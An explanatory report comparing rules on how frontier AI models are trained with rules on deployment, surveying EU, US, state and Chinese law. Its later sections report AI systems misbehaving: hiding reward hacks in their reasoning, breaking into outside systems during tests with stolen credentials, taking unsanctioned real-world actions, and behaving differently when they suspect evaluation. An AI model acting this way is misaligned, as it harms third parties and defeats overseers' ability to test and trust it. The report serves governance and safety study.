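# Regulating how frontier AI models are trained versus regulating the models that are deployed

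## What is the difference between a rule about training and a rule about deployment?

A training rule is a legal requirement about how a company makes an AI model, including the data, training methods and computing power it uses, the security around the model, and the checks made along the way. A deployment rule is a legal requirement about the finished model or its use. Deployment rules cover tests before release, disclosure to users, liability for harm and bans on particular applications.

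Public debate often fails to distinguish rules about training from rules about deployment. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems, but the press calls them all "AI legislation".

Most of the argument about training rules concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which usually take very large amounts of computing to train. Some writers define the term by danger instead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the question in 2023, preferred the first definition,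 which shifts as models improve, because a fixed threshold of risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art.

### From raw data to release

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training sets them. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

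The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Claude Mythos Preview, a model the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because the company published an unusual amount about how it was developed.

Developers begin by collecting data, much of it from the public internet, and then remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want a model to learn. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. A regulator could require developers to publish a summary of this process, get consent from the people whose data they take, or remove hazardous material. Outsiders can observe only a little of the process. Anthropic's web crawler identifies itself, so website operators can tell that it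 has visited, but they cannot tell what data the company bought, generated or discarded.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Computing power is the natural thing to regulate at this stage. A legislature can set a compute threshold and require a licence or a report for any training run that crosses it. If the developer rents its chips, both it and the cloud provider will have records of their use. Toner and Fist thought compute was relatively easy to define, measure and verify, but they expected developers to find creative ways of counting it, much as people in the United States split up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

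In post-training, the developer turns the base model into something people can use. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Rules about training technique mostly apply to post-training, where compliance is particularly hard to see.

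Many models now write out their reasoning (the "chain of thought") before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of misbehaviour. A government might plausibly ban developers from penalising what a model writes there during training, because the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that was affected by such a penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as finding that the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

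If that practice became law, a breach might go unnoticed. Anthropic also tries to keep its scoring away from the chain of thought, and it failed to notice its own lapse for some time. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, and had also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. That check takes little work, but it requires access to the training records, and the public learned of the error from Anthropic's disclosure.

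Developers test saved copies of a model, known as snapshots, throughout training, and test the model again at the end. Anthropic ran some tests on a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, which had no safeguards. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, which looked for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons. A regulator could require such tests. An outside body with access to the model can repeat a test, but it cannot check a developer's claim about how it trained the model in the same way. Some governments already have access by agreement. Google, for example, took part in a voluntary US process for examining models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

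Developers usually use a model internally before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's infrastructure. That was at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes a gap of weeks or months as normal.

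The internal version of a model often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. It may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. A regulator could require developers to report the risks of internal use or to limit which employees have access. Kwon and Casper point out that compliance with either rule is hard to check, because internal systems don't attract the user complaints, press coverage and attention from rivals that products on the market do.

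To release a model, the developer combines it with other software, such as an interface, tools and filters that block harmful requests. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. The choice matters greatly to a regulator because the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Mythos Preview was released only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work.

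A hosted product also includes more than the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. In June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A rule about safeguards could treat the two products differently, but a rule about training could not, because both came from the same training process.

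### Process, properties and use

Two companies could, in theory, produce identical weights, even though one obtained consent for its data and kept its reward code away from the model's reasoning and the other did neither. This case is artificial, but it gives a fairly exact way to tell rules about training from rules about deployment.

Training rules govern the process used to make a model, while deployment rules govern the finished model's properties or its use. If two companies train their models differently but the models give the same answers to the same tests, a training rule can permit one and forbid the other. A rule on properties has to treat them alike, because they pass or fail the tests together. A rule on use applies to what somebody does with a model, such as an employer screening job applicants with it, and which company trained the model may not matter.

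Other writers divide the field differently. Curl and Rozenshtein sort rules by the actor they bind, from chip designers to end users, which helps a legislator decide whom to regulate. Their scheme is less useful for separating training rules from deployment rules, because its "model developers" category includes reports on how a company trained a model alongside watermarks and tests on the result. *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, by the campaign group PauseAI, sorts rules by stage instead (hardware and algorithms, training runs, deployment, usage). The group argues that earlier intervention gives more safety, but that claim is contested and the classification does not depend on it.

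A country can also regulate training through a condition on sale. It can impose a training rule directly on developers in its own territory, but not on developers abroad. Because it controls its own market, however, it can prohibit the sale of any model that was not trained in a stated way, wherever the training took place. This market-access condition applies at sale, as many deployment rules do, but it requires the seller to prove a fact about training. The records needed to prove it may be held in another country by a company that does not want to disclose them.

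In 2023, Toner and Fist described a mild version, a registry of frontier models in which registration could be a condition of legally using, selling or buying a model. To register, developers would report their training compute and key facts about their data. A stricter rule would require particular methods as well as disclosure. European law has some of the same structure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that, under the code of practice for general-purpose models, providers assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market, and continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable.

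A rule that applies only when a model is sold would not cover a developer's best model if the developer deployed it only internally.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that assessing whether a rule is enforceable should start with asking whether compliance can be observed. It is easy to establish whether a company submitted a model for review before release, but much harder to establish whether its internal practice matches its public promises, and enforcement then depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. The table applies that question to nine sample rules.

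| Sample rule | Kind | Stage it touches | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | Process | Data collection | The developer's dataset records; crawler visits confirm a small part |
| Obtain a licence for runs above a compute threshold | Process | Pre-training | Records of chip use, from the developer or its cloud provider |
| Do not reward or penalise written reasoning | Process | Post-training | Reward code and samples of what it received |
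| Protect the weights from theft during training | Process | Pre-training to internal deployment | Security audits, attempted break-ins by hired testers, access logs |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Properties | Testing | Access to the model, ideally also without its safeguards |
| Watermark the model's output | Properties | Post-training or integration | Samples of output and a tool that detects the mark |
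| Report the risks of internal deployment | Use | Internal deployment | The developer's own logs and reports; whistleblowers |
| Do not use the model in hiring | Use | After release | Employers' records and applicants' complaints |
| Sell only models whose developers did not penalise written reasoning | Process, enforced as a market-access condition | Post-training, with the duty arising at sale | The same reward code and samples, possibly held abroad |

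Several of these rules do not fit neatly into one row. A reasonable way to classify them is by the evidence needed to prove a breach. A rule works as a deployment rule if examining the finished model is enough for an inspector to determine whether it was breached, and as a training rule if the inspector needs the training records, whatever the statute calls it.

A deployment rule that requires a capability test can also change how a model is trained, though it leaves the choice of method to the developer. When early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed worrying behaviour, Anthropic added new reinforcement-learning tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra privileges or exceeding the scope of its task. A developer that must pass a test before release will make similar changes. Training also continues after release, since developers often fine-tune a model again to update it,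 and each update produces a new set of weights that someone may have to test.

A watermark requirement can be a rule about deployment or training, depending on how the model is released. The developer of a hosted model can add the mark with software that runs alongside the weights. Users of an open-weight model can leave that software out, so the mark can survive only if the developer trains the model to produce it. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that determined users can remove watermarks in any case.

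A rule about securing model weights begins as a training rule but stays relevant for as long as the model is useful, because the weights are still worth stealing. Liability is even harder to classify, and PauseAI concedes that it could belong at several of its levels. A court imposes liability after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying damages may change what a developer trains.

Sometimes a company breaks a rule when it collects training data, and the penalty is the loss of the finished model. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies to delete whole models in cases of egregious data misuse, including one involving photographs obtained by deception.

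## Which laws regulate training today, and which regulate deployment?

The event that triggers a legal duty and the activity the duty covers can belong to different stages, so it helps to look at them separately. The European Union's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, but much of what the company must then document happened during training. California's frontier law covers a company from the start of a large enough training run and mostly requires it to publish information.

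### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The legal definition, which Aspen Digital reproduces, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many different kinds of task. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether for payment or free. It makes no difference where the developer is based or where it trained the model.

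It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Once the model does useful work there, it is hardly a prototype any more, and there is a serious argument that the Act covers it unless the company built and uses it solely for scientific research. But one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation without creating duties, exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

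Once a developer sells into the EU, its duties also cover training. It must document its training methods, its main design choices and the reasons for them, where its data came from, and how much computing and energy it used. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see this documentation. The developer must also publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, a duty that a recital extends to training done abroad. These are disclosure and record-keeping duties, so a company that penalises its model's written reasoning may have to document the practice, but they do not require it to stop.

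The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that critics dispute. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can begin before the model is sold. Developers can usually tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because they reserve computing power well in advance. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold as having it.

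The extra duties include red teaming (testing a model by attacking it), incident reporting and cybersecurity (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. This last duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating how developers train frontier models, but it does not specify which methods they must use.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, signatories write a risk framework, evaluate models at trigger points during development, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They can set the trigger points by training compute, among other things. The chapter's examples of mitigations include filtering the training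 data and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, as well as filtering a finished model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or have the developer withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let officials learn a good deal about how a company trained its model, but the strongest sanction they can impose is to exclude the model from the market.

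The duties can also pass to a company that modifies somebody else's model. Fine-tuning is perhaps the most contentious issue in dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, according to Oxford Law Blogs. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating the modifier as a developer once it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model, which few customers will do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It mainly eases the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, those used in areas such as recruitment or medical devices, and postpones most of the duties on them until December 2027 or later. One postponed duty is the Act's most direct rule about training, which requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The amendment also allows more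 developers to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

It adds one new prohibition. Companies may not put on the market a system that is intended to produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. But the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images in general. The suggested safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters and usage restrictions, so a company could comply by retraining its model or by putting better software around the same weights.

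### American states

Two earlier American measures covered more of the development process, but neither is in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with their security measures and red-team results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have a written safety protocol and a means of full shutdown before they began training, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

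A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The codified text, available from Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party" to run, alter, copy or build into another product. A company can therefore be a frontier developer for months before it deploys anything.

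Some duties under California's SB 53 apply before a model is deployed. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only the transparency report on a particular model is not required until that model is deployed.

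SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. Bullock (2026) complains in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with a bare-bones document and that California has no realistic way to demand more. But a developer must follow its own framework, so any promise it makes there about training methods becomes enforceable. For example, California has no rule against penalising a model's written reasoning, but a developer that promised in its framework not to do this and then did it could be fined up to $1 million, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise little.

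New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both with California's law. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and their penalties for repeat violations go up to $3 million. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, which matters for training rules because an auditor may be the only outsider who sees the records. Bullock doubts that this will work well at state level because the companies choose and pay their auditors, the statute sets only vague standards for the work, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write more precise ones.

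California's AB 2013 is almost the reverse of SB 53, because it applies when a system is released but concerns the data used to develop it. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post a summary of that data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law covers small developers as well as frontier ones, and it doesn't restrict which data they use.

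Texas comes closer to forbidding development. Its AI law, TRAIGA, prohibits developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, and developing one that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. The prohibition still depends on the system's purpose, so a developer who uses the same techniques for a lawful purpose doesn't violate it.

### The federal fight over "development"

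Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. When the Trump administration became worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, which were not designed for that purpose. Bullock describes an order barring foreign nationals from the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. The order restricted a finished model, and the government imposed it without any statutory process for judging frontier AI.

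Much of the argument in Congress has been about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

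On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Their 269-page discussion draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would have left in place general laws, common-law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office. In exchange, large developers would have had federal duties much like California's and been audited by licensed outside organisations.

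The draft's effect then depended on the meaning of "development". As Bullock quotes it, the draft defined the term as what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment". That included "determining training or fine-tuning objectives", training the model or substantially modifying its weights, and "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment" whether it met safety or capability thresholds. The definition therefore covered more than training. A state law requiring dangerous-capability tests before release is a deployment rule, but the draft would have counted it as regulating development because the testing happens before deployment.

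Bullock thinks courts would probably have stopped a state from avoiding federal preemption by regulating the sale of a model instead of its training, and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from animals treated in ways it considered inhumane, but a federal statute reserved slaughterhouse regulation for the federal government. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and struck it down. By the same reasoning, if developers could comply with a state law on model sales only by training differently, that law would regulate training.

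That reading would cover more than the three frontier statutes. Bullock expects that it would also have displaced Texas's TRAIGA and California's AB 2013, and perhaps the many state laws meant to protect children from harmful chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar distinction among chatbot laws. A law about how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a law that a company could satisfy only by changing training, testing or design before release might not. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's own office accepted that the draft would reach AB 2013 and parts of California's watermarking law.

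Business groups such as the Business Software Alliance backed the draft, while the trade-union federation AFL-CIO and consumer advocates attacked its preemption clause (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In mid-June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was still arguing against it in a December debate, where he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

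Obernolte and Trahan then split up their draft. Its frontier provisions became the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. The new bill dropped the definition of development and the three-year limit. It would instead stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the bill's targets. AB 2013 would probably survive, since the data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

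The bill expressly preserves state rules on how people use or deploy AI, as long as they place no substantive duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". It therefore distinguishes mainly between developers and everyone else. Because the list includes release, this provision does not preserve a rule requiring developers to publish safety information when they release a model, even if that rule resembles a deployment rule.

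The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government more power over training than any state frontier law provides. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without first filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. More importantly, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on fresh findings. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. Fines for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day. The government could therefore halt a training run, but the bill does not list acceptable ways to conduct one.

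On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of another revision of the bill, with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those requirements would regulate how models are made. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not published the full text.

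As of early December, the FRONTIER Act had not become law. The present Congress ends in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, and any bill still pending then must be reintroduced. A federal minimum standard would leave California, New York and Illinois free to write stricter training rules, but the July version would have denied them access to the disclosures and audits they would need to enforce such rules.

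Other pending bills also differ in how far they regulate training or deployment. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause AI systems trained on more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. One of its tests is a training cost of $100 million, but it covers only systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an agent built on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face shortly before Lieu introduced the bill. That breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written would probably not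 have covered it.

### China

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public so, as in the EU, a kind of deployment triggers the rules.

Once triggered, China's rules on training are more intrusive than those in Europe or America. Developers must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take steps to improve the accuracy and diversity of the data. If they use people to label data, they must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. In 2024 Chinese authorities also issued a technical document to guide safety assessments, under which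 developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

Services capable of influencing public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessment examines both the training data and the finished model's answers. After release, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the problem through measures such as further training. Much of this serves censorship as well as safety, since the content that models must avoid includes political speech. Still, these rules show that a government can attach detailed training requirements to a product's launch if it is willing to inspect the developer's records.

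### Provisions that touch the training method

Very few of these provisions prescribe or forbid a way of training. China's data rules do, and so will the EU's data-quality standard for high-risk systems once it applies, and both concern training data. None of the frontier laws in force in the EU or the American states requires a specific training algorithm, forbids a particular kind of reward or caps the size of a training run. When these laws address training, they mostly require developers to keep records, assess risks, protect the weights or follow plans they wrote themselves.

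| Law or bill | What triggers the duties | What the duties cover | Rule on how to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing on the EU market; notification on crossing 10^25 operations | Training records, data summary, copyright policy; risk reduction, testing and security for the largest models | None; the developer chooses its mitigations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly postponed) | Placing on the market or putting into service | Data quality, among other duties | Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative |
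| EU ban on sexual-abuse and non-consensual imagery (2026) | Placing on the market, putting into service, or use for that purpose | Intended or foreseeable output, and safeguards | None; data cleaning and refusal training are options |
| California SB 53 | Starting a run above 10^26 operations; deployment for the model report | Risk framework, internal-use summaries, incidents | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
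| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, plus outside audits in Illinois | Much as in SB 53 |
| California AB 2013 | Making a generative AI system available to Californians | Summary of training data | None |
| Texas TRAIGA | Developing a system for a forbidden purpose | The system's purpose | Forbids purposes, not methods |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | Training above 10^26 operations; deployment; imminent catastrophic risk | Framework, audits, incidents, registration, emergency orders | None, but an order could halt development |
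| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Data, labelling, output; registration for most public chatbots | Lawful data, labelling standards, correction of illegal output |

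## What can training rules reach that deployment rules cannot?

Anderljung and colleagues made an early case in 2023 for regulating development as well as release. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and that a model's abilities can spread quickly beyond its developer. They wanted regulators to have visibility into development and raised the possibility of licensing it.

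But they asked for little control over training methods. Their minimum standards were risk assessment, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. They specified what developers should do before or during training only in their examples of stricter standards: assess the risks before a run, avoid large jumps in capability between generations, and use the best available alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as intended). They called these practices nascent. The evidence has grown since then, and it supports some training rules much better than others.

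### Harm before release

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, they spent a weekend using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get the answers to the problem they had been set. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also got into a real organisation's systems during a security test mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this case and three similar ones. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group.

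A law that takes effect when a company sells a model would not cover such incidents, but a rule about training methods may not have prevented them either. The immediate failures were in containment and monitoring, and Transformer notes that detection took several days at best and sometimes months. A government could require isolated test environments, live monitoring and prompt reporting without regulating how companies train their models. Those rules would govern how a model is used, but they would apply before it is sold, so this argument is partly about when a developer's duties should begin.

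The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's internal use of the model. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, because reviewers could not reproduce long-running, networked tasks in that time. The institute wants control to depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

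The risk of theft is a better argument for a training rule. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a developer may build a dangerous model deliberately, to study it, or learn that a model is dangerous only from its own tests. Even if the company never releases the model, someone could steal it. The centre's example, the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023, is imperfect because Meta was already sharing them with researchers. Still, a model is worth stealing as soon as training produces a capable snapshot, so a security duty that begins at release comes too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add risks that no test of a model would cover, such as the loss of secret algorithms or sabotage of safety systems by insiders.

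The hardest case for a release-based law is a model that helps build its successor. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The estimate is for an internal model, not for Mythos 5.2, which customers can use. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research and said that humans are still involved in the parts it has automated. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and may differ between companies.

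If the higher estimates are right, an unreleased model could have its largest effect on the training of the next one. It might write the reward code, choose the data or decide which experiments to run. Testing the next model before release could catch some of the resulting faults, but it wouldn't show whether a person or a model had made those choices. A training rule could require the developer to record which parts of the process a model ran and which of its decisions a person reviewed.

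### Weights that nobody can recall

An open-weight release is permanent, so a regulator has to act beforehand. This permanence alone supports a strict test before release, which is a deployment rule. It supports a training rule only if the developer cannot make the model safe enough with measures added at the end.

There is good evidence of this problem for dangerous knowledge, because refusal training is easy to undo. CFG cites research in which a few adversarial examples bypassed a model's safety training, and says removing such safeguards can cost as little as $200.

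*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether it works better never to teach a model about biological threats. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. A list of suspect terms picked out documents, and a classifier judged those documents. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the finished models on text about biological threats.

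Safeguards added after pre-training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such an attack. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times better than existing methods. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be better at working out a missing fact from related science. The tests used questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, so the results don't directly measure whether a person could make a weapon with the model's help. Filtering probably works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove documents about a particular pathogen, but hacking skill is hard to separate from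 the programming skill that customers want, and no obvious set of documents makes a model dishonest.

A regulator might not need to inspect the data, because it could attack the finished weights as the researchers did and forbid release if the dangerous knowledge came back too quickly. Under the evidence test used earlier, that is a deployment rule, even if developers could pass only by filtering their data. Its weakness is that it applies after training, when a developer that fails may have to pay for pre-training again. Developers would need to know the standard before they began training, and would then have a strong reason to lobby against a late change. The rule would also cover only the attacks that the regulator thought to try.

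### Tests that a model may recognise

Deployment rules rely heavily on testing, which is less informative if models behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that announcement, says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026).

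That number shows that evaluators cannot assume Mythos 5.2 takes their scenarios at face value, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. The number should also be compared with how often the model considers the possibility during ordinary work. If it wonders about tests nearly all the time, the thought does little to separate a test from real use.

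Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction.

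A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A regulator can therefore still learn a good deal from a failed test, and has more reason to doubt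 a passed one.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Training records might help by showing whether Anthropic had trained the newer models on scenarios much like AISI's. If it had, good results on those scenarios would be weaker evidence of how the models behave in other situations. The records probably wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a model can also learn what tests look like from ordinary web pages.

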